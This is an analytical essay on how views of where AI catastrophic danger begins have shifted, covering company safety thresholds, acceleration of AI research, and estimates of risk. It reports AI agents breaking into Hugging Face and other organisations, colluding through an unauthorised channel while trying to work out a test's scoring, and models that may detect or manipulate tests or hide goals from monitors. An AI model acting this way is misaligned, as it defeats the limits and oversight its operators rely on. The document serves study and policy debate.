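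| Measurement | Result | How it could rise without faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, METR | About tenfold growth a year | Models improve at tasks with clear answers but not at research |
| Research that Claude "leads", Anthropic | Under 1% to 26%, February to August 2026 | People spend the time saved on supervision |
| Agent workdays per human workday, OpenAI | 3.1 in mid-August 2026 | Agents run longer but produce little of use |
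| Code written by Claude, Anthropic | Over 90% in September 2026 | Engineers accept more code than they need |
| Growth in benchmark scores, METR | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Benchmarks reward the skills that improve most easily |

### Noticing a change of pace

Even a perfect index would show a speedup late, because ordinary variation between models would hide it at first. Suppose a company's score rises by one point a month, and individual models land up to three points above or below the trend. If the pace doubles, models will be only three points above the old trend after three months, which could easily be chance. After nine months the gap will be nine points and the change will be clear, but by then the company will have made eighteen months' worth of progress at the old pace.

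METR dated the change at Anthropic to October 2025 and published its finding thirteen months later. That delay somewhat overstates the problem, because the pace may have risen gradually and METR believed AI's share of the speed-up had grown over time. A company could also shorten the delay by measuring its own models as they finish training, as Anthropic does.

A new kind of model can also speed up progress for a while without any feedback from AI to AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Measured acceleration also depends on the index used. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guessed that Anthropic's index and Epoch's can disagree because Anthropic's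 contains more programming and agent tasks while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics. He preferred Anthropic's because programming skill is more likely to start a feedback loop.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

A doubled pace of research does not by itself show that recursive self-improvement has begun. The earlier calculation with k, Yudkowsky's measure of returns, applies here too. Suppose AI help raises a company's pace of research from 1 to 1.5, and the better models this produces raise it again. If each gain is half the one before, the pace will approach 2 and level off. If each gain is as large as the last, it will pass 2 and keep rising. After two rounds, the pace is 1.75 in the first case and 2 in the second, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

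Before METR's report, several outside researchers had judged that the process was not sustaining itself. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. The writer Ramez Naam reached a similar view that month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, and interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's own analysis of requests from its researchers found that agents' success rates had generally risen between January and July, but people still intervened frequently, which is consistent with Naam's view that they were doing much of the steering.

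Others put more weight on where the trend was heading. A September paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others included tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki had already called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Some of the people with the best access to the data were therefore among the most worried. They also lead companies that benefit when people believe their models are powerful, although that motive doesn't easily explain a call for mandatory rules.

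METR's findings strengthened the case for worry but didn't settle the question. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Most of the speed-up came from researchers using AI as an assistant. The waiting agents in Anthropic's workforce study suggest that human attention limits progress for now. That limit would weaken if agents needed less direction, and nobody can tell from the current pace how soon that will happen.

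Experts had disagreed in the same way a year earlier, at a July 2025 workshop. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on the workshop from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, records no agreement on how likely extreme acceleration was. It still calls automated research a potential source of "major strategic surprise" that warrants immediate preparation.

### Break-ins before the threshold

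While the companies were debating how fast their research was going, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. In August, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

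Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, one of them unreleased, had breached three real organisations in tests that its staff had set up wrongly. Some of the tests took place as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

None of this came close to a catastrophe, even by the lower 2023 definition. But the agents ignored limits that people thought they had set, while Anthropic still judged that its models had not reached the research threshold. The break-ins depended on hacking skill, a connection to the outside world and a goal that the break-in served, and an agent can have all three without any talent for designing better AI.

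The Hugging Face attack is also relevant to the weakest part of Karnofsky's argument about large populations of AI copies, the assumption that the copies would cooperate. In the attack, more than half of a group of agents joined in something nobody had asked them to do. But they were all working on the same test, which gave them a common purpose that AIs belonging to rival companies would lack.

OpenAI shut down part of its training system on 20 July and restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Then, on 7 August, it found preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and confined Astra to more secure systems. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used on Astra-class models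 fell by a further 59%. Its researchers shifted capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. A company that responds to a threshold by restricting one model may therefore slow its overall research very little.

By OpenAI's own account, its models reached the most serious level of danger in hacking well before they could do a researcher's job. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It began releasing the model two days later, and Axios reported that it would limit the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI announced its research intern that same week, but still expected to need until March 2028 to build an automated researcher.

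This order of events fits poorly with the view that automated research comes before the other dangers and brings them closer. A defender could reply that AI help with research was already speeding up progress in 2026, so Astra's hacking ability may have arrived earlier as a result, or that programming skill helps with both hacking and research, so the two abilities may rise together. Either reply keeps automated research as a reason for concern but weakens the case that it would be the first warning.

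### A threshold for access and trust

Anthropic's 2026 policy lists "capability or usage" thresholds, and the one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings fits these incidents better, although they were much less serious than the harm it covers. This threshold depends heavily on usage. It requires the heavy reliance and wide access described earlier, but only a "moderate capacity" for pursuing goals independently and for deception, if together these make sabotage leading to a catastrophe plausible.

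The same model could answer customers' questions about a phone bill, or it could write the code that trains its successor and analyse the tests that staff use to decide whether the successor is safe. A laboratory examining the model would get identical results in both cases, but only in the second could the model shape future AI systems without anyone noticing. The company could cross the automated-research threshold just by giving the model new permissions.

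The scale of use also matters. If a model does something harmful in one of every ten million decisions, a team that relies on it for 100,000 decisions a month has about a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one that month. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and at the same rate about 100 of them would be harmful. A model deliberately hiding its goals would be worse, because it would choose when to do harm.

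Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 over the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, which passed about 50 of them to people. Staff therefore relied on AI for much of the supervision as well as the work.

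Anthropic recommends that a developer's case for safety get stronger as the risk grows. While sabotage is only plausible, a developer might simply argue that its models are not capable enough to carry it out. Later it would probably need to divide up access, review code, monitor its models and produce evidence that they don't tend to deceive people. Anthropic says it can't guarantee always meeting this standard, because models may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests.

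A threshold of this kind has practical advantages over one for the pace of research. A company can look up which systems its models can reach, without fitting a trend to benchmark scores. Anthropic's index is also better evidence for this threshold than for one on pace, because the share of research that Claude leads is a fairly direct measure of how much the company depends on Claude. A company can also go back below the threshold by withdrawing access, but it can't take away its rivals' knowledge of how to train a model.

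Ability still matters, since a weak model with access to everything might do only clumsy damage that staff would notice and repair. Companies also tend to give more capable models more access, so ability tests help show when the question will become urgent. But these tests can't show on their own whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the same model can be on either side depending on its access. Anthropic writes that the threshold may later apply to AI inside governments. A ministry would then decide how much to trust the model, and the developer that had tested it might not know which systems the ministry had let it use.

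## What caused each move

Attention moved from seed AI to decisive strategic advantage, then to transformative AI, then to autonomous replication, and then to automated AI research. How much each move should persuade anyone depends on its cause. If someone refuted the earlier view, there is more reason to think the danger starts at the later milestone. But if people moved only because they needed something they could test, the later milestone is more practical without being any more likely to be where the danger starts.

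Six causes seem possible. Somebody may have refuted the earlier view, or the view may have stopped fitting how developers built AI. People may have stopped asking when runaway growth starts and begun asking what should trigger safeguards. They may have needed a milestone they could test for. Models may have come close to the old milestone without doing visible harm. Companies may have wanted a milestone that burdened them less, especially with rivals close behind.

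| Possible cause | Seed AI to strategic advantage, 2014 | Strategic advantage to transformative AI, from 2016 | Transformative AI to replication, 2023 | Replication to automated research, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier view refuted | No evidence found | Partial: Christiano and others disputed the sudden jump it relied on, but nobody disproved it | No evidence found | Partial: Anthropic decided that its first replication line was too low |
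| AI built in a new way | No evidence found | Weak: Cotra based her 2020 forecast on the cost of training large models | Strong: GPT-4 could use tools and complete some of the steps | No evidence found |
| Question changed to what should trigger safeguards | No evidence found | No evidence found | Strong: companies were writing policies that had to say when protections would increase | No evidence found: companies were already asking this |
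| Testable milestone needed | No evidence found | Weak: economists can measure growth, but nobody can test one model for it | Strong: ARC could try individual steps on GPT-4 before its release | Evidence against: testers had better tests for replication than for research |
| Models neared the line without visible harm | No evidence found | No evidence found | No evidence found | Partial: scores on replication tests rose, but a leading critic agreed that Anthropic had not crossed its line |
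| Commercial or competitive pressure | No evidence found | No evidence found | No evidence found | Disputed: critics blamed it, and OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its rules to its rivals' |

### Reading the table

The first column is almost empty because Bostrom kept the earlier idea. He used the term "seed AI" and included self-improvement in his growth equation, but he also asked who would hold power afterwards.

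The second move has a clearer explanation. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) found that Christiano and Grace had dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in ability but still worried about AI with the wrong goals. According to Adamczewski, three parts of Bostrom's case depend on that jump: that one AI could gain a decisive advantage, that people could not solve the problem by trial and error, and that a treacherous turn was likely. If ability grows gradually, weaker AIs would probably try to deceive people and fail, which would serve as a warning.

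The dispute over sudden jumps helps to explain why "transformative AI" spread as a milestone, but it is a weaker explanation of why Karnofsky proposed it. He introduced the term in 2016, two years before Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds. Grace had already expressed doubts about Bostrom's argument in 2014, but Karnofsky wanted a term for deciding what to fund, and his definition allowed for both sudden and gradual change.

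The move to replication is the easiest to explain because three strong causes coincided in 2023. None of them shows that the danger begins with replication. A company that needs a testable trigger will choose from the abilities it knows how to test.

The same reasoning does not explain the last move. Before they had evidence of acceleration, companies replaced a milestone that had good tests with one they still struggle to measure. Two years after Anthropic added its research threshold, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt still expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

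Anthropic's stated reason was that faster research could bring every other danger closer before safeguards were ready. This is a seventh kind of cause, a better argument for the new milestone rather than a fault in the old one. Anthropic also kept the older worry about replication open. Its 2024 policy, quoted in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, described the new checkpoint as a step towards automated research and towards "other capabilities that may warrant similar attention", and gave replication as the example.

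### Whether companies move lines for their own convenience

In April 2025 Miranda Bogen, director of the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, said it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems approached them. She was commenting on OpenAI's revised framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Critics have made similar charges about Anthropic's 2024 and 2026 revisions, and the evidence differs for each.

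#### Anthropic in 2024

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the new version "more flexible and nuanced". The company had reviewed its first year under the policy and found small breaches, such as finishing a set of tests three days late. It concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

The critic who had objected to this revision's reliance on the judgement of senior staff withdrew part of the objection in the comments on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, after another reader pointed out that the 2023 policy did not set its tests in advance either. The reader also noted that the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer would only rule on a case that staff had already made.

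*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accused the company of passing off its replication threshold as only a warning line, and the writer apologised after somebody compared the documents. The post also says that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. An Anthropic employee added that the company's tests fell well short of drawing out the model's full ability, but that the model was too far from the threshold for this to matter. If that is right, Anthropic did not rewrite the policy to escape a threshold its model had already reached, though it may have expected a later model to reach it.

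SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, made a complaint that has held up better. Its representative had expected the policy to become more specific as the technology advanced, and warned that a company that only has to argue its models are below a threshold can change the standard afterwards. Anthropic later relied on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold, which shows how loose such an argument can be.

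#### OpenAI in 2025

OpenAI's earlier rule barred it from releasing high-risk models, but the 2025 framework allowed their release with suitable safeguards. OpenAI also wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, but was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

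Replication roughly fits Bogen's pattern. When OpenAI removed it from the list of risks that could halt development, models were improving quickly on replication tests. OpenAI's stated reason was that the harm is not yet well understood. That is true, but the company could have kept a provisional threshold while it studied the problem, as it had in 2023.

The company did not move its hacking threshold when Astra reached it, although this meant restricting access to the model's full abilities. A critic could say that declaring the threshold reached had little effect on the business, since the release began the same week, while a defender could say that a company putting convenience first would not have made the declaration.

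#### Anthropic in 2026

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite, gave the fullest explanation anyone has offered for moving a line. He is also an interested party, as an employee of the company and the husband of its president, Daniela Amodei.

He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He said their purpose was to push companies to work urgently on safeguards, to try out rules that governments might adopt, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He now thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough for serious danger to be prevented, but late enough for a warning to persuade governments.

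His example was Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to adopt stronger protections because it could no longer show that the risk from its newest model was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, so it remained unclear whether its line had been crossed.

Karnofsky also said that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. The old policy implied that the company would by then need security good enough to stop state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to do this in time without a pause, possibly lasting years, or something equally drastic. He thought that if one company paused, it would look deluded and encourage its rivals.

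The factual part of the charge is true, since Anthropic changed its policy partly because its models were approaching thresholds with consequences it was unwilling to accept. Karnofsky denied that the company acted because its current models were dangerous, and said he wished it had made the change much sooner.

Lines tend to move as models approach them, partly for an innocent reason. While a threshold is years away, nobody has to work out exactly what it means or how burdensome the safeguards would be, so its faults stay hidden. But if a company can redraw a line whenever it gets close enough to see the burden, the line can't restrain that company, even if every revision is sincere.

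Many people had believed that Anthropic's policy would bind it. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens. GovAI notes that the commitment always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened it to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI still faulted Anthropic for letting people think the commitment was firmer than it was.

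#### Costly triggers

According to GovAI, the company justified the change partly by saying that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare thresholds crossed, because crossing one would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. A company in that position could mislead the public without anyone lying, if its staff looked harder for flaws in alarming evidence than in reassuring evidence.

Something like this may have happened in the survey about Claude Opus 4.6, when Anthropic followed up only with the employees who had given worrying answers.

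If the argument about incentives is right, Anthropic should have become more candid once crossing the threshold had less serious consequences for it. The record since then is mixed. Its public risk report in August 2026 put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Zinner recounts that METR, which had seen the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures and thought the public report understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold.

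Anthropic's November declaration that it had met the threshold supports the argument. But the declaration appeared in a share prospectus, where leaving out a serious risk can expose a company to lawsuits, and Zinner found no announcement on the company's website. The risk of lawsuits may have encouraged the company's candour as much as the less burdensome trigger did.

Critics of the rewrite feared that Anthropic would no longer slow down for safety. GovAI shared this worry at first, though less strongly than others, because it had doubted that the company would ever really pause. It came to a more favourable view, partly because it preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise the company would not keep. By the end of November Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, though no rule required this and the company alone decided how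 long to wait. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that staff had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems.

#### The direction of the changes

Convenience could explain most of the revisions, but not all, because most made a threshold harder to cross or reduced what a company had to do after crossing it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all removed replication as a trigger. Anthropic's February 2026 policy also dropped the lower of its two research levels and the written safety case required at that level. Its July version added a second baseline that made the remaining threshold harder to reach, a week before the date at which METR thought the company might already have crossed it.

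Other changes added thresholds or made them easier to cross. When Anthropic demoted replication in 2024, it created the research trigger in its place. In April 2026 it redefined doubled progress, which made that threshold much easier to cross, judging by the policy's own example figures. Google added levels for AI that deliberately evades oversight when it removed its level for replication.

The changes seem to reflect both learning and self-interest. The case for self-interest is strongest for February 2026, when Karnofsky himself linked the change to the burden of approaching thresholds, and weakest for October 2024. Neither motive shows where the danger begins, because a company can move a threshold to the right place out of self-interest or to the wrong place after honest study.

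### Whether views changed or speakers did

The prominent view of which milestone begins the danger can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 people are worried about AI and 80 of them think the danger begins with seed AI. Ten years later, 900 newcomers have joined, and only 90 of them hold that view. Its share has fallen from 80% to 17%, although none of the original 80 has given it up.

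The early shifts probably came from Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom each adding to the discussion, rather than from any of them changing his mind. None of them announced that he had been wrong about which milestone begins the danger.

The later moves involve many of the same people in new jobs. Karnofsky was a grant-maker when he proposed transformative AI as a milestone, and he later rewrote Anthropic's safety policy. Dario Amodei, whose opinion he relied on in 2016, now runs Anthropic. Cotra forecast transformative AI before working at METR. A funder needs to know whether AI deserves money, and a company needs to know what to do about its next model, so one person could consistently choose a different milestone in each job.

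A few people did change their minds. Kokotajlo found an error in his own argument about strategic advantage and began to focus on points of no return. Karnofsky gave up the idea of a single risk line.

Yudkowsky has changed his account of how AI gets built but not of where the danger lies. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that developers now grow AI by training it rather than writing its code by hand, and they find this more alarming because nobody can specify what the resulting system will want. They still place the decisive danger at superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than any person at almost every mental task. They argue that if anyone builds one with methods like today's, everyone will die.

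The book also aims to set the trigger for action far below any plausible danger, whereas companies have tried to set theirs just below the danger point. Because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international ban on unmonitored clusters with more computing power than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024.

Readers persuaded by the book can therefore say that the warning signs moved but the danger point didn't. Those who worry about gradual loss of control would disagree, because they think the catastrophe doesn't require a superintelligence. Nobody refuted either view, and both groups were still publishing in 2025.

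The oldest idea, recursive self-improvement, may have changed least in the end. It was prominent in 1965, and it is what Anthropic's 2026 research threshold is meant to detect and Amodei's 14-day waiting period is meant to slow. It had never been wholly absent from policy. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, put a model that could survive on its own and a model that could do AI research by itself under the same critical level, so two milestones that look like successive views were part of one definition at that company.

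## How confident anyone can be about where the danger begins

Automated AI research is the fifth prominent answer in sixty years to the question of where the danger begins, and it became the leading one only around 2024. How much the history of the other four should lower confidence in it depends on whether people found those answers wrong, improved on them, or moved on to a different question.

### Four abandoned answers

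The philosopher Larry Laudan's 1981 paper "A Confutation of Convergent Realism" lists scientific theories that worked well for a time but that scientists later rejected. One held that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and another that light travels through an invisible ether. Laudan concluded that success is a poor reason to think a theory true. Other philosophers have gone further and inferred that scientists will probably reject today's successful theories too.

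Someone could reason the same way about AI. People have abandoned seed AI, decisive strategic advantage, transformative AI and autonomous replication as the point where catastrophic danger begins, so they will probably abandon automated research too. By Laplace's rule of succession, four abandonments out of four give a 5 in 6 chance that the fifth answer will also be abandoned.

That figure depends heavily on how one counts the cases. The four are not independent, because Bostrom built on seed AI and several of the same people took part in the later moves. If together they carry only as much information as one independent case, the rule gives 67%. Most of them were also not refutations. If a case counts only when someone has shown the earlier answer to be wrong, arguably none of the four qualify, and the rule gives 17%. Because the result can range from 17% to 83% depending on the count,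 the rule can't do much to settle the matter.

The theories Laudan cited had made predictions that came true, which gave people a reason to believe them. No proposed milestone has that kind of support, because nobody has observed the point where danger begins. Confidence that it begins with automated research should therefore be modest, regardless of what happened to earlier milestones.

Even someone who expects views to shift again can't tell whether the next milestone will be an earlier or a later stage of AI progress. The early signs of replication that Anthropic watched for in 2023 were far below the superintelligence that Bostrom had in mind, and automated research lies somewhere between them.

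In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own. Similarly, I. J. Good's readers in 1965 were not debating an AI that rents servers under a false name and pays its own bills. Anyone assigning probabilities to possible danger points today has reason to reserve some for one that nobody has proposed yet.

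### One causal chain

Philosophers who disagree with Laudan often point to the parts of rejected theories that scientists kept. In 1989, John Worrall gave the example of the physicist Augustin Fresnel, who worked out equations for the reflection of light while believing in the ether. Physicists gave up the ether but kept the equations.

Good's reasoning has survived in a similar way. On this reading, the milestones are stages of one process in which AI does AI research, progress speeds up, AI becomes far more capable and numerous, and finally somebody or something gains power that nobody can resist. An AI could get beyond its developer's reach at any stage by replicating itself. Shifting attention from decisive strategic advantage to automated research then means watching an earlier and more visible stage of the same process.

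Some recent changes support this. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) treats machine learning research and misalignment as one risk area, and describes research ability as a possible contributor to several kinds of severe harm. A GovAI staff member speculated in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google merged the two because they could lead to harm in similar ways.

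But if people were closing in on the truth, their answers should be converging. Anthropic has repeatedly changed its definition of the research threshold, and conceded in July 2026 that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Gradual disempowerment does not fit the chain either, because people could lose their influence without any burst of AI research or bid for power.

A person could also accept the whole chain without knowing where the danger begins, because that depends on how fast the process runs, and the chain gives only the order of events.

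### Different questions

The milestones may answer different questions. Some mark the start of a dangerous process, while others mark its point of no return or serve as an early warning. Yudkowsky asked when an AI's growth would run away, Bostrom asked who could dominate the world, Karnofsky asked what deserved funding, and companies asked when to add protections. If views shifted because people were asking a different question, the shift is weak evidence that any of the answers was wrong.

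This explains the early shifts well, but not Anthropic's change in 2024, when the company gave a different answer to the same question of what should trigger stronger safeguards. It also doesn't explain away the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano, who made incompatible predictions about how much warning people would get.

The history contains one clear reversal, about an early warning sign, and several changes of subject. That is too little evidence to greatly raise or lower anyone's confidence that the danger begins with automated research. The case for that view has to rest on the argument about speed and safeguards, and nobody has seen automated research run its full course. It is reasonable to spread one's belief over several milestones.

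### Dividing up the probability

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has already passed the point where catastrophic danger begins, a 40% chance that the point is automated research, a 30% chance that it comes later, and a 10% chance that no such point exists. They assume that automated research has not begun in earnest, and they plan to start strict safeguards when it does.

Those safeguards would come too late in 20% of cases, even if they worked immediately. If they took a year to build, they would also be too late in the 40% of cases where the danger begins with automated research, for a total of 60%. A company can reduce that additional 40% by acting on a forecast, as Anthropic's policy allows.

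Having passed the danger point means that a catastrophe has become possible, and it may not have happened yet. The fact that none has happened is some evidence that the point still lies ahead. How strong it is depends on s, the chance that the danger would have shown itself by now if it were real:

chance that AI has passed the point = 0.20 × (1 − s) ÷ (0.20 × (1 − s) + 0.80)

| Chance the danger would have shown by now | Already passed | Automated research | Later point | None |
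|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 18% | 41% | 31% | 10% |
| 50% | 11% | 44% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 2% | 49% | 37% | 12% |

Someone might think there is a 20% chance that the danger has already begun, and then see no sign of it. If the danger had a 50% chance of showing, that estimate falls only to about 11%. If it had a 90% chance, the estimate falls to about 2%. A quiet period is therefore strongly reassuring only to someone who believes that danger would almost certainly have shown.

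### Hidden and delayed danger

There are good reasons to doubt that a real danger would have shown itself by now. One is that the models people worry about most in 2026 are only months old. Suppose someone starts with a 20% estimate that the danger already exists. If a real danger had a 1% chance of showing itself in any month, a full year without any sign of it would lower that estimate only to 18%. At 5% a month, the estimate would fall to 12%.

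Another reason is that some dangers would stay hidden. Suppose that in half the cases where AI has passed the danger point, it would give no sign before the catastrophe, as with Bostrom's treacherous turn. Then even decades without trouble could not bring the 20% below about 11%, because a quiet period rules out only the dangers that would have shown. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this kind of problem among the limits of its assessment. The company's models might be better at acting covertly, and more often aware that they are being tested, than it believes.

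A further difficulty is that if the only sign were human extinction, nobody would be left to notice it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in "Anthropic Shadow" (2010) that people can underestimate the risk of such disasters because they can only look back on a history they survived. ("Anthropic" here refers to observers, not the company.) The effect would not apply to a catastrophe that left people alive but powerless.

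Evidence can also raise the 20%. If the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were twice as likely in a world past the danger point as in one that had not reached it, they would raise the figure to 33%. Someone who thinks badly configured tests would have produced them in either world should not change the figure. Two people can therefore agree on the starting numbers and the events but reach very different estimates because they disagree about what a dangerous world would look like.

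### Acting before any alarm

If no one knows which milestone begins the danger, one response is to act well before every plausible candidate. Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is the classic statement of this view. It opens with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two other people in the room, who were working for the psychologists, ignored it.

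Yudkowsky thought that the students had looked at each other to decide whether it was acceptable to react. Smoke is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but an alarm lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected no such alarm for human-level AI. He argued that experts would keep disagreeing until very late, and that even those closest to the work might be surprised. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers achieved powered flight, Wilbur told Orville that it was fifty years away. In 1939, three years before he ran a chain reaction in uranium, Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that one was impossible.

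The essay is about when human-level AI will arrive, but its argument is at least as strong for the point where danger begins, which might produce no visible sign at all. Examples like Wright and Fermi show that experts can be wrong by decades, but not how often, because Yudkowsky chose cases in which the technology came earlier than expected. Many confident forecasts of AI, including Good's, predicted it too early.

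Anthropic later tried to build something like an alarm, hoping that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it reported that this had mostly not happened.

Later in the year the evidence did change some minds. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced over the previous few months that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that work on the risks could keep up. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. People who stood to lose money from a slowdown had responded to the evidence, which is more than one would expect from the smoke experiment, but there was still no signal that everyone accepted.

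### How far ahead anyone can see

The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He wrote that Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 km/h when the driver needed to stop. After Amodei announced the 14-day wait in November, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 km/h figure to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

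How much to slow AI development depends on how much warning people can expect, just as a safe driving speed depends on how far the driver can see. With a second to react on a dry road, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 63 metres from 85, and 28 metres from 50. A driver who can see 40 metres ahead is therefore safe at 50 km/h but not at 85. In Häggström's fog, where drivers can hardly see their own hands, no speed is safe. Anthropic was late to recognise its own past accelerations, which is not encouraging.

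Häggström also supposed that a runaway process would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he feared, which he considered optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended would total 12 to 18 months.

The comparison to driving in fog leaves out competing developers. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A critic could answer that this is a reason to negotiate a stop that covers everyone, not evidence that continuing is safe. An unknown danger point also makes it hard to say when a stop should end. If developers could not tell that danger was near, it is unclear how they could tell that it was safe to start again.

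### Learning along the way

Others conclude nearly the opposite, that if nobody can work out in advance where the danger lies, people may have to find out by building and using AI in small steps, with each system only a little more capable than the last.

OpenAI made this argument in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single dramatic moment. In that case, it wrote, developers should practice by treating present systems with more caution than they seem to need, as it had done with GPT-2 in 2019. By 2025 it expected a series of steadily more useful systems, and it argued that the way to make the next system safe is then to learn from the current one. It added that releasing systems gives the public time to adapt and reveals misuse that a laboratory would not have imagined.

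Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what goes on inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back. In his view, a careful company can develop safety methods and spread them, because rivals copy those that help attract staff and customers. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

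This approach has worked for some risks. Anthropic's policy pushed the company to develop better classifiers, which screen users' requests and a model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company has kept improving its safeguards since. The approach suits misuse because people who try to get around the safeguards leave records that staff can study.

An AI that hid harmful goals would leave no such record, or would leave a misleading one. Learning in small steps also requires failures that are small enough to survive. Someone who sees an 11% chance that AI has already passed a danger point that would stay hidden should expect gradual release to teach nothing useful if that has happened. Amodei's promise to stop would not help either, because nobody would see a reason to stop.

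The two arguments conflict less when applied to particular uses of a model. Releasing a chatbot to millions of people produces many small, visible failures, while letting the same model help train its successor produces fewer, and the successor may inherit them. So someone unsure where the danger begins could allow the release but delay the research. Amodei's waiting period is a weak form of this. Someone who wants a full stop would reply that selling chatbots pays for the research.

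### The zone of ambiguity

Developers have had to write rules before this argument is settled. A company that sets a threshold in advance expects its tests to show whether a model has crossed it, but Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. In some cases its models had clearly come close to a threshold, though staff could not tell whether they had passed it.

Its example is biology, which Karnofsky also used to argue against a single risk line. Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that an amateur could make a weapon. The company calls this the "zone of ambiguity". Its large trial did not end the uncertainty, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. If a company releases a better model every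 four months, the results of a year-long trial will be about a model three generations old.

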